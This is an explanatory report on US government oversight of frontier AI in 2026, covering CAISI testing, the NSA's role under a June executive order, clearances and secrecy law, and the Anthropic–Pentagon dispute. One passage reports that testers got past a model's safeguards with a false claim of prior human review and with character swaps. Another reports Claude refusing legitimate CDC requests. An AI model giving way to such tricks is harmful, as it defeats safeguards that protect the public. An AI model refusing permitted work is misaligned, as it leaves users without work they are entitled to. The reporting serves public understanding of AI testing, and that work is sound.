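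ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* credits the document partly to the NSA's "Super Intelligence Security Center" and to a NIST centre called CAISSI. These are apparently the AI Security Center and CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, renamed after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

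### CAISI's civilian agreements

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

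By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes provide a version with weaker safeguards, because testers can't judge how well a model writes attack programs if it refuses to write them. In return, a company can learn about flaws it has missed. Testers working with Anthropic found they could get past a model's safeguards by claiming a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping some of the characters in it. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses.

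The public has sometimes learned the results. In 2025, CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. But in June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had reined CAISI in, an episode that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to ask about press reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). His letter relies on those reports and doesn't independently confirm the order.

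CAISI was already weak. It has no permanent basis in law, so a president can reshape it without asking Congress. SecureWorld reported that Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted four days as its director before White House officials forced him out over his ties to Anthropic. The officials were reasonably worried about conflicts of interest, but a rule against ties to the labs would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models.

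President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security made the institute the labs' main point of contact for voluntary testing, while the NSA handled classified tests of hacking ability. Trump's memorandum of 5 June revoked Biden's. In May, *The Washington Post* had reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" to deny the agencies early access to models useful for hacking and defence, but said that Commerce should also have a role in AI policy.

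### The order of 2 June, step by step

Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, gives the most important decision to the NSA. It applies to models with advanced hacking abilities and works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests for how well a model can hack. They consult other officials, including the Commerce Department through NIST.
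2. They set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".
4. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
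5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies.

The 30-day period in the order's fourth step ends when the trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does, though accounts of the order often describe the step as a review before release. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that an earlier draft asked for access up to 90 days in advance. Thirty days leaves little time to test a complicated system, but it is a long delay for a company whose rivals may release something better next month.

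Nothing in the order's testing scheme authorizes compulsory licensing. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, argued that the scheme is still less voluntary than it looks. A developer can decline to hand over a model but "can't decline the label", he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). He is right about models already on sale, because the NSA can test them as any customer could. But the NSA would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased model. The order attaches no legal duty to the label, though customers and investors may react to it anyway.

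A secret benchmark can also make it hard for a developer to contest a wrong result. Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 60. A model that succeeds at 55% of such tasks on average would score 60 or more by luck about 18% of the time. A developer who could see the tasks and the score might ask for a second run, or point out that three of the tasks were faulty, but under the order the developer might receive only the verdict. The government has a good reason for some secrecy, since a detailed set of hacking tests would help attackers improve their tools, but that doesn't explain why a developer with a secure site and cleared staff should have no way to contest a result.

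A company that participates gets one fairly clear benefit, a say in who gets its model first. Early access could also be valuable to the partners. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before criminals get anything similar would have that month to find and repair flaws in its software. But the order contains no criteria for choosing partners, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. It would therefore allow officials to favour either the hospitals and utilities that most need help or firms with good connections in Washington.

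### The framework that nobody published

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that they had finished by the deadline at the start of August, but they did not publish it. The scheme was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner discussed what was still unclear in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Everything known about its contents therefore comes from people who attended meetings or spoke to someone who had.

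In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), several sources described a framework for reviewing AI models before public release. A covered model must be closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private, and must have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. The sources said the framework doesn't clearly define either of the last two terms. During the review, models would sit in highly secure environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Various officials would take part, so no single office would control the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

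Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate idea of what the public will get. But if the testers find something alarming, the developer will already have spent most of its money and probably announced a release date.

"State of the art" is an awkward test for danger. If it means the best models available, a model may count as dangerous in August but not by the following summer, even though it can still break into the same systems. A second-rate model with one dangerous skill might never qualify. A fixed score on the hacking benchmark would avoid both problems. The order seems to have been written with one in mind, so the people who described the framework may have seen only part of how it works.

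The framework also leaves out open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. This is its biggest gap as a safety measure. A developer can withdraw a closed model if something goes wrong but can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so testing an open model before release is the last chance to find a serious problem in time. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy, because a government that wants foreigners to build on American open models instead of Chinese ones has a reason not to slow the release of the American ones.

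OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft of the framework and sent joint comments. They asked to run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference during development, and the White House agreed, according to Politico reporting in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes sense to consult the companies that would use the framework, but those not invited to the August meetings did not know what it contained, according to Axios, which makes it hard for smaller developers among them to prepare.

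Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask which agencies would decide that a model was a risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a secret annex if necessary. Their party has since won both houses of Congress, and several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January they should be able to subpoena the framework, although much of what they get may not be made public.

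### How voluntary is the review?

Critics on both the left and the right think the review is voluntary in name only. The progressive Center for American Progress argues this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation made a similar argument in late June in its essay *What Should Be Done* (2026). As examples, the essay said that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable because of security fears, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, also described press reports of the request to OpenAI.

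Both events happened before the framework was ready, so they are evidence of how the administration treats the labs in general, but not much evidence of how the framework operates. Cutting off access to Fable would be the more serious of the two, since OpenAI could in principle have refused a request. If the government did cut off access, it used a power that the June order's testing scheme did not give it, and the essay doesn't identify that power.

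The government has many ways to pressure a lab into accepting a voluntary review. It buys AI, funds research, controls exports and decides who works on classified systems, so a lab that wants its money or approval will think hard before refusing. But a licensing system would let the government forbid a release by law and punish a company that went ahead, and nobody has shown that the framework does this. "Strong pressure" seems more accurate than "licensing", at least until the text is public.

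### Using the models

The NSA is also a customer. Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to a wide range of models and was working closely with frontier companies (Defense One, 2026). *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he did not name the companies in the testing programme. Spy agencies can use models to translate and sort large numbers of intercepted messages. They can also look for flaws in foreign software with the same models that help defenders find flaws in American software.

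The June memorandum is meant to speed this up. It directs the defence and intelligence agencies to quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers, so that their staff no longer use older models than the public does. It also calls for exchanges where agencies can share models and data across networks with different levels of secrecy, and for a range where they can test AI for national security work.

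A company that serves its model over the internet can see what customers ask and block abuse. Once the model runs on a classified network, the company may no longer see how the government uses it. The memorandum also calls for contract terms that would reduce the company's control by preventing it from switching off or changing a model the military depends on.

The memorandum forbids the agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or ideological bias, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying those limits. EPIC, a US privacy group, dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). That may be too harsh, because existing constitutional and statutory limits still apply. But the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court. It also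 revoked the guidance that accompanied Biden's memorandum, including a list of prohibited uses, and ordered a replacement policy within 90 days.

### Putting the intelligence chief in charge

The White House created the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to coordinate its work on AI, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as chair. The June order had spread this work among more agencies, putting the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws, the NSA in charge of the covered-model label, and CISA in charge of protecting civilian government networks.

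A single chair might settle disputes like the one between Commerce and the spy agencies. Clayton oversees the intelligence community, which ought to let him compare what different agencies know about threats to the labs. But those agencies are also customers for the labs' models, and many want early access. If CAISI wanted to publish a finding that the NSA preferred to keep secret, they would have to argue their cases to a chair whose main job is intelligence.

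Law enforcement has a separate role. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This could make prosecutors' dealings with the labs awkward, because a lab whose own agents break into someone's network during a test needs the government's help but may also be a suspect.

### One agency that protects, judges and exploits

Suppose that, during a government test, a new model discovers an unknown flaw in the software of a popular router. The NSA staff who defend networks would want the manufacturer to fix it because American companies use the router, but the agency's spies might want to keep it secret because foreign ministries use the router too. The discovery would also count towards the model's score, and a high score could get the NSA early access to the model, which its hackers would like to use.

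The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to address the first conflict. Officials from several agencies weigh the benefit of keeping a flaw secret for spying against the danger that someone else will find it, then decide whether to tell the manufacturer. The NSA plays an important part in running the process, and the public cannot see individual decisions.

The NSA's record gives some reason to worry. NIST's 2006 guidance on cryptography included a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. The next year, outside researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in the method could hold a hidden key to its output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this, and NIST later dropped the method. The NSA also kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years for its own use. After hackers stole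 and published the NSA's program for exploiting it, others used the program in 2017 to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted British hospitals.

Supporters of the arrangement reply that nobody else can do the job. To judge whether a model hacks as well as a state does, a tester has to know how states hack, and much of that knowledge is secret. The NSA can also be a good defender. In 2020 it told Microsoft about a dangerous flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, and publicly took credit.

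A more recent case supports both sides. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The agencies examined the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Few organisations know enough about cryptography to make that judgement. But the NSA's job also includes breaking codes, and the statement did not name the affected systems, so outsiders had little to check. Still, the agencies told the public about the problem and urged companies to upgrade, which makes it harder for spies to exploit.

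AI may also make it less useful for the NSA to keep software flaws secret. Suppose the developer of the model in the router example gives it to 50 trusted partners after the review, and each has a 5% chance of finding the same flaw in a given month. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one finds it in the first month is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. The NSA could hope to keep the flaw secret for only a few weeks, so it would lose little by reporting it. This reasoning holds only if many partners get the model and at least some of them search the same software. The NSA helps decide who those partners are.

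The June order's clearinghouse is supposed to check newly discovered flaws and get repairs to the people who need them. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* describes the NSA as one of the clearinghouse's coordinators, along with the Treasury and CISA. The NSA could use its knowledge to sort the urgent flaws from the trivial ones, but it might also see many flaws before anyone has repaired them.

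The NSA's expertise justifies having its staff write hacking tests and interpret the results, but it doesn't establish that the NSA's director should make the final decision. In late 2024 the Commerce Department's institute chaired a government task force on testing AI for national security risks, and the NSA contributed experts. The same division of labour could have worked under the June order, with the NSA supplying evidence and CISA or Commerce deciding. The NSA would then have had to persuade an agency that did not want to use the model for spying.

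In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended a much bigger separation, moving the NSA's defensive branch into a new agency. The NSA instead merged its defenders with its spies in 2016, arguing that each side learned from the other. A full split would probably be slow and expensive, and some of the best people might not move. Taking the final decision on models away from the NSA's director would require only an amendment to an executive order.

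### How Britain divides the work

The British government keeps two of these roles further apart. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies on how to defend themselves, is part of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. But the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, belongs to the civilian Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute relies on voluntary access, cannot block a release and publishes many of its findings.

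Britain's AI Security Institute isn't fully separate from the security services. It works with them and keeps some results private, and when ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025, they also moved its focus towards crime and national security. But its staff have tested American models before release, sometimes jointly with their counterparts at the US Commerce Department, so it is still a useful counterexample to the claim that only a spy agency can judge a frontier model.

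That access depends on American companies and now perhaps on the American government. The people who described the August framework to Axios did not know whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. If it can't, a lab that joins the framework may have to wait before showing a new model to the British testers, who may never have seen the rules requiring the wait.

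## How secrecy law, clearances and contracts bind a company

When a lab accepts help from an intelligence agency, its obligations depend on the kind of help. The NSA's public advice comes with no obligations, but the agency can share a classified warning only with people who hold clearances, and they may not repeat it to uncleared colleagues. A lab that wants to store classified documents or run its models on classified data in its own offices needs a facility clearance, which affects who may run the company, who may own it and what it must report to the government.

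### Getting a facility clearance

A company can apply for a facility clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors it and explains which work requires classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines the company's ownership, management and finances. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

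The company must name a senior manager who answers for security, a facility security officer who runs it day to day, and an official in charge of detecting insider threats. All of them must be US citizens with personal clearances as high as the company's. Other directors and executives can usually remain uncleared if the board formally excludes them from classified information.

The company also signs an agreement to follow the government's security rules. DCSA inspectors visit, interview staff and rate the company's security. If the company doesn't fix serious weaknesses, DCSA can withdraw its clearance, and the company loses its classified work. Between visits, the company must report changes in ownership or management, suspicious approaches by foreigners, and troubling information about employees with clearances. The lab's security office therefore regularly gives the government information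 about the lab's own staff.

Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, but its terms stay in force for as long as the company holds classified material. Each employee's promise of secrecy normally lasts for life, and courts enforce such promises strictly. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it to the agency. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book because he had broken his agreement, even though the government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information.

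Classified technical work can be harder to undo than a contract. Suppose a lab trains a model further on classified intelligence reports. The new weights might reproduce parts of them, so the government would treat the weights as classified too, and the lab could not move them to its commercial servers. Researchers on the project might also be unsure how much they could tell their colleagues about which training methods worked best.

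Many contractors limit these effects by putting classified work in a subsidiary and formally excluding the parent company. This spares most employees the rules, but the people who built the model, and who know most about how it fails, may never find out how it performed in classified work.

### When a foreign state owns part of the lab

A company seeking a facility clearance must disclose foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), including any foreign owner of 5% or more of its shares, foreign directors, and significant foreign debts and income. This matters to frontier labs, which need enormous amounts of capital and have raised some of it abroad. A state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI, and one from Qatar has invested in Anthropic.

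If DCSA thinks the foreign interest could gain access to classified information or influence classified work, the company must agree to a mitigation instrument. The table shows how the instruments would affect a hypothetical lab partly owned by a foreign state's investment fund.

| The fund's position | Instrument | Who sits on the board | What the fund may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of shares, no right to a director | Board resolution | No change | What other shareholders of its size learn |
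| 20%, with a right to one director | Security control agreement | The fund's director, plus at least one outside director whom DCSA approves | Business information, but nothing classified |
| 60%, with control of the lab | Special security agreement | The fund's directors, but a larger number of outside directors | Business information, but nothing classified |
| 60%, with control of the lab | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Americans whom DCSA approves cast the fund's votes | Mostly financial results and plans for a few major transactions |

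If the fund holds a 6% stake, the lab's board passes a resolution stating that the fund will not have access to classified information and cannot influence classified work. The fund keeps its investment and loses almost nothing.

With a 20% stake, the fund may send a director to board meetings, but that person must leave when the board discusses classified work. The board's outside director must be a US citizen with a clearance and no previous ties to the fund or the lab. The outside director and the lab's cleared executives sit on a permanent security committee of the board. The lab must also control visits from the fund and monitor emails, calls and shared computer systems.

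At 60%, the fund might want two directors, and a special security agreement would then require at least three outside directors. The lab could still have trouble getting Top Secret work, because the government may first have to find that sharing such information with a foreign-controlled company serves the national interest. Under a proxy agreement, the fund would give up its votes on nearly everything, and under a voting trust it would also give up legal title to its shares. Under either arrangement, it would keep a say in a few decisions, such as selling the company, merging it or declaring bankruptcy. Because the owner is a foreign government, a separate law would bar the Pentagon from giving the lab contracts that require access to the most sensitive kinds of information, unless an official granted a waiver.

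These rules protect classified information and, to some extent, export-controlled technology, but a lab's unreleased weights and training plans may be neither. At a board meeting, the fund's director could ask when the next model will finish training and how much better it will be, and only the lab's own confidentiality rules would stop the chief executive from answering. The lab may also need the fund's money again next year, which gives the fund influence that none of these instruments can remove.

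### What the government can make secret

Scientists have sometimes kept dangerous research secret without being legally required to. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues withheld a result showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could not get enough of. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous AI, tells this story as background to the secrecy that governments later imposed. Labs now keep most of their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so the government seldom needs to order them to. Secrecy law matters for those who want to publish, such as university researchers and companies that release their models' weights.

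Suppose a lab uses only its own money to find a training method that needs two-thirds fewer chips. Several laws might let the government keep the method secret, and they differ in scope.

Officials probably could not classify the lab's method under the ordinary system, because the government neither owns nor controls it. They could have done so if the lab had developed it under a defence contract. The terms on which a lab accepts public money can therefore determine who controls its discoveries.

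Nuclear secrets are an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, even if whoever worked it out has never dealt with the government. The definition doesn't cover training methods, but a model that pieced together a bomb design from physics textbooks might be creating Restricted Data, and the lab would then have nuclear secrets on servers that nobody had approved for them.

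The government can also impose secrecy through the patent system. If a patent application describes something that could harm national security, the Invention Secrecy Act lets officials block the patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. The order lasts a year and can be renewed, and inventors can claim compensation. In 1978 the NSA obtained orders against two inventors of encryption devices, then backed down after they protested publicly. The law covers private inventions, but a lab can avoid it by not applying for patents, and labs that already keep their methods as trade secrets give up little by doing that.

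Export controls probably have the longest reach. They apply to privately developed technology. Under the "deemed export" rule, a lab that needs a Commerce Department licence to send a technology to China generally also needs one to show it to a Chinese citizen working in its US office. Permanent residents are exempt, so the rule would not have covered Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI.

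In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have extended export controls to the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. In May, the new administration said it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. Export controls have generally exempted published information, so a lab that posted its method online would mostly escape them. Closing that exemption would raise First Amendment problems.

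### The bomb article and the encryption program

American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, in which the government blocks a publication in advance. In 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher derive a test from prior restraint law that requires the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

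In 1979, the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Although Morland had no clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews, Judge Robert Warren blocked the article, relying on the Atomic Energy Act and on the danger that it could help another country build the bomb. Six months later, before an appeals court had ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

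No higher court decided whether the government may treat privately discovered information as secret from birth. Warren's ruling is a weak precedent for AI. He applied a law about nuclear information, and Congress has passed no such law for AI research. He could also point to a specific weapon. A method that makes training cheaper might eventually help someone do harm, but so might a better chip or a good textbook, and it would be hard to call the danger immediate. The government would have a better case against publishing model-written instructions for a biological weapon.

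The main precedent for software comes from a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classed such software as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish it. He argued that this kept him from freely teaching his method or discussing it at conferences. In 1996, a federal judge ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel upheld the ruling in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

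Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on the *Bernstein* appeal, which they read as denying protection to object code, the form of a program that machines run, but the panel took no position on that question. Their conclusion may still be right, since people write algorithms partly for other people to read and hardly anyone reads a list of weights. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a court might see some expression in that.

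Mark and Scher think the government would find it easier to license the release of models than to classify research. Courts have accepted some licensing systems that restrict speech, if decisions come quickly and the applicant can challenge them. Either policy would need a new law, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize an agency to use such large powers. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

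A lab that agrees by contract to keep secrets in return for government data or money has little chance of escaping the agreement later by invoking free speech. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, failed when he used that argument against his own secrecy agreement.

### How other industries enforce security

If Congress wanted labs to meet a security standard without making their research secret, it could copy the rules for other dangerous or sensitive businesses. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules for chemical plants, electricity networks, nuclear reactors, cloud services, health records and payment cards, along with two sets of rules for defence contractors, one of which is the programme that issues facility clearances. It also draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

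They identified four things a regime needs: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and penalties for breaking the rules. A regime can fail if any one is missing. For example, inspectors lost the power to enforce the chemical programme's standards when Congress let its legal authority lapse in July 2023.

Companies comply with security rules for very different reasons. A nuclear plant cannot operate without a licence. A defence contractor can ignore the rules if it gives up its contracts. A shop that mishandles card data may have to answer to the card companies, which set their own standard and can make it hard for the shop to take payments.

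For AI, Mitch and colleagues worked out four options and rated them:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress makes standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Developers must meet standards to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| An industry body certifies developers | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
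| Developers regulate themselves, with government help | Low | Low | Light |

Under the compulsory option, the Commerce Department would inspect labs, test their defences with staged attacks and protect whistleblowers. It could fine a lab or suspend its operations. The option for federal suppliers would extend an existing programme that approves cloud services, and the main penalty would be losing approval. Under the industry-run option, an industry body could publicly remove a developer from its list.

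These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they are plausible. The rating for industry certification may be a little high, because AI has no equivalent of the card companies to require it. A lab without a certificate could keep selling its models unless insurers, cloud providers or large customers insisted on one.

The option for federal suppliers depends on how much the labs want the government's business. In 2026 one lab gave up a large government contract because it would not accept the terms.

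### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the policy by technical means.

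In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and on surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no supplier could have a veto over the military.

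On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one would treat the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

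Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This was potentially the most damaging threat, because Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also sell to the Pentagon.

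The formal designation in March was narrower and covered the use of Claude in defence work. It relied on a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote after the public announcements. He warned that Anthropic could alter or disable its model during a military operation. He also held the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it. On 4 March, after the designation, he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

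### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because the Pentagon had used two different laws.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Could it act before hearing the company? | No | Yes |
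| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivering it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before using it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic.

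The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law. The majority thought Anthropic "manipulates" Claude simply by training it to refuse some tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant under this law.

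The Pentagon's worry had some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal during a battle could be much more serious. The Pentagon could test for such refusals and keep an older model if a new one failed, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why that would not be enough. But no test can cover every situation, so some risk would remain.

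The courts also disagreed about free speech. The Washington majority relied on timing, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only when the company rejected the contract term. This is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute, but it doesn't explain as well why Michael's memorandum listed the company's dealings with the press among the reasons it had become a greater risk.

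Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, argued that the law covers hostile or deceptive manipulation, and that the majority's reading would let officials penalise any contractor that enforced terms they disliked. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover all of them. National Law Review adds that it might also cover an ordinary software company that can push out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The Pentagon would still have to find that removing the product was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough, but the court accepted its word on both points fairly readily.

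On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers nearly every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government replied in November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. But the court turns down most such requests, so three cases are weak evidence that it will take this one.

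### Who had the leverage?

The Pentagon's designation could hurt Anthropic even if the company eventually won its case. Anthropic told the Washington court that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April, the judges refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed what they described as a fairly contained financial loss for one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a conflict.

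The September ruling lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, but the limits of that ban are vague. A contractor unsure whether the ban covers an accounting program that uses Claude may find it simpler to drop Anthropic altogether. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

But Anthropic survived its refusal. The Washington court noted reports that the company's value had risen above $900 billion since the ban. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year. A start-up that made half its sales to the military would probably have had to give in.

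The government found it hard to give up Anthropic. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model, and the press reported that the NSA had begun using it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Officials may have thought they could manage the risk for some uses but not in combat, though they gave the California court no evidence explaining the difference.

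The government depends less on any one lab when several can do the job. The Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic within hours of breaking with it, when OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the military. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safety terms "safety theater."

An earlier dispute followed a similar course. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. A refusal can keep one company out of a programme for a while and delay the work, but it seldom stops the programme. Refusing would have more effect if all the leading labs refused the same thing. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity.

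Labs can also get much of what they want by helping to write the rules, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did when they commented on the White House's draft framework for reviewing models. By September 2026 Anthropic had also given a few congressional offices a draft AI safety bill. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, defended the draft by saying that lawmakers had asked what the company's proposals would look like as a bill, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

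The draft would override some state laws on AI safety. Cimino said the company would accept this only in return for strong federal rules, and promised to revise the wording. Thezvi replied that the rules in the draft were nowhere near strong enough. Anthropic would also benefit from overriding state laws because it would have fewer sets of rules to follow.

Under the same proposal, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment as evidence. The government would have to persuade a judge before acting. The Pentagon needed only a memorandum to exclude Anthropic, which then had to go to court to challenge the decision.

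## The argument for a government-run AGI project

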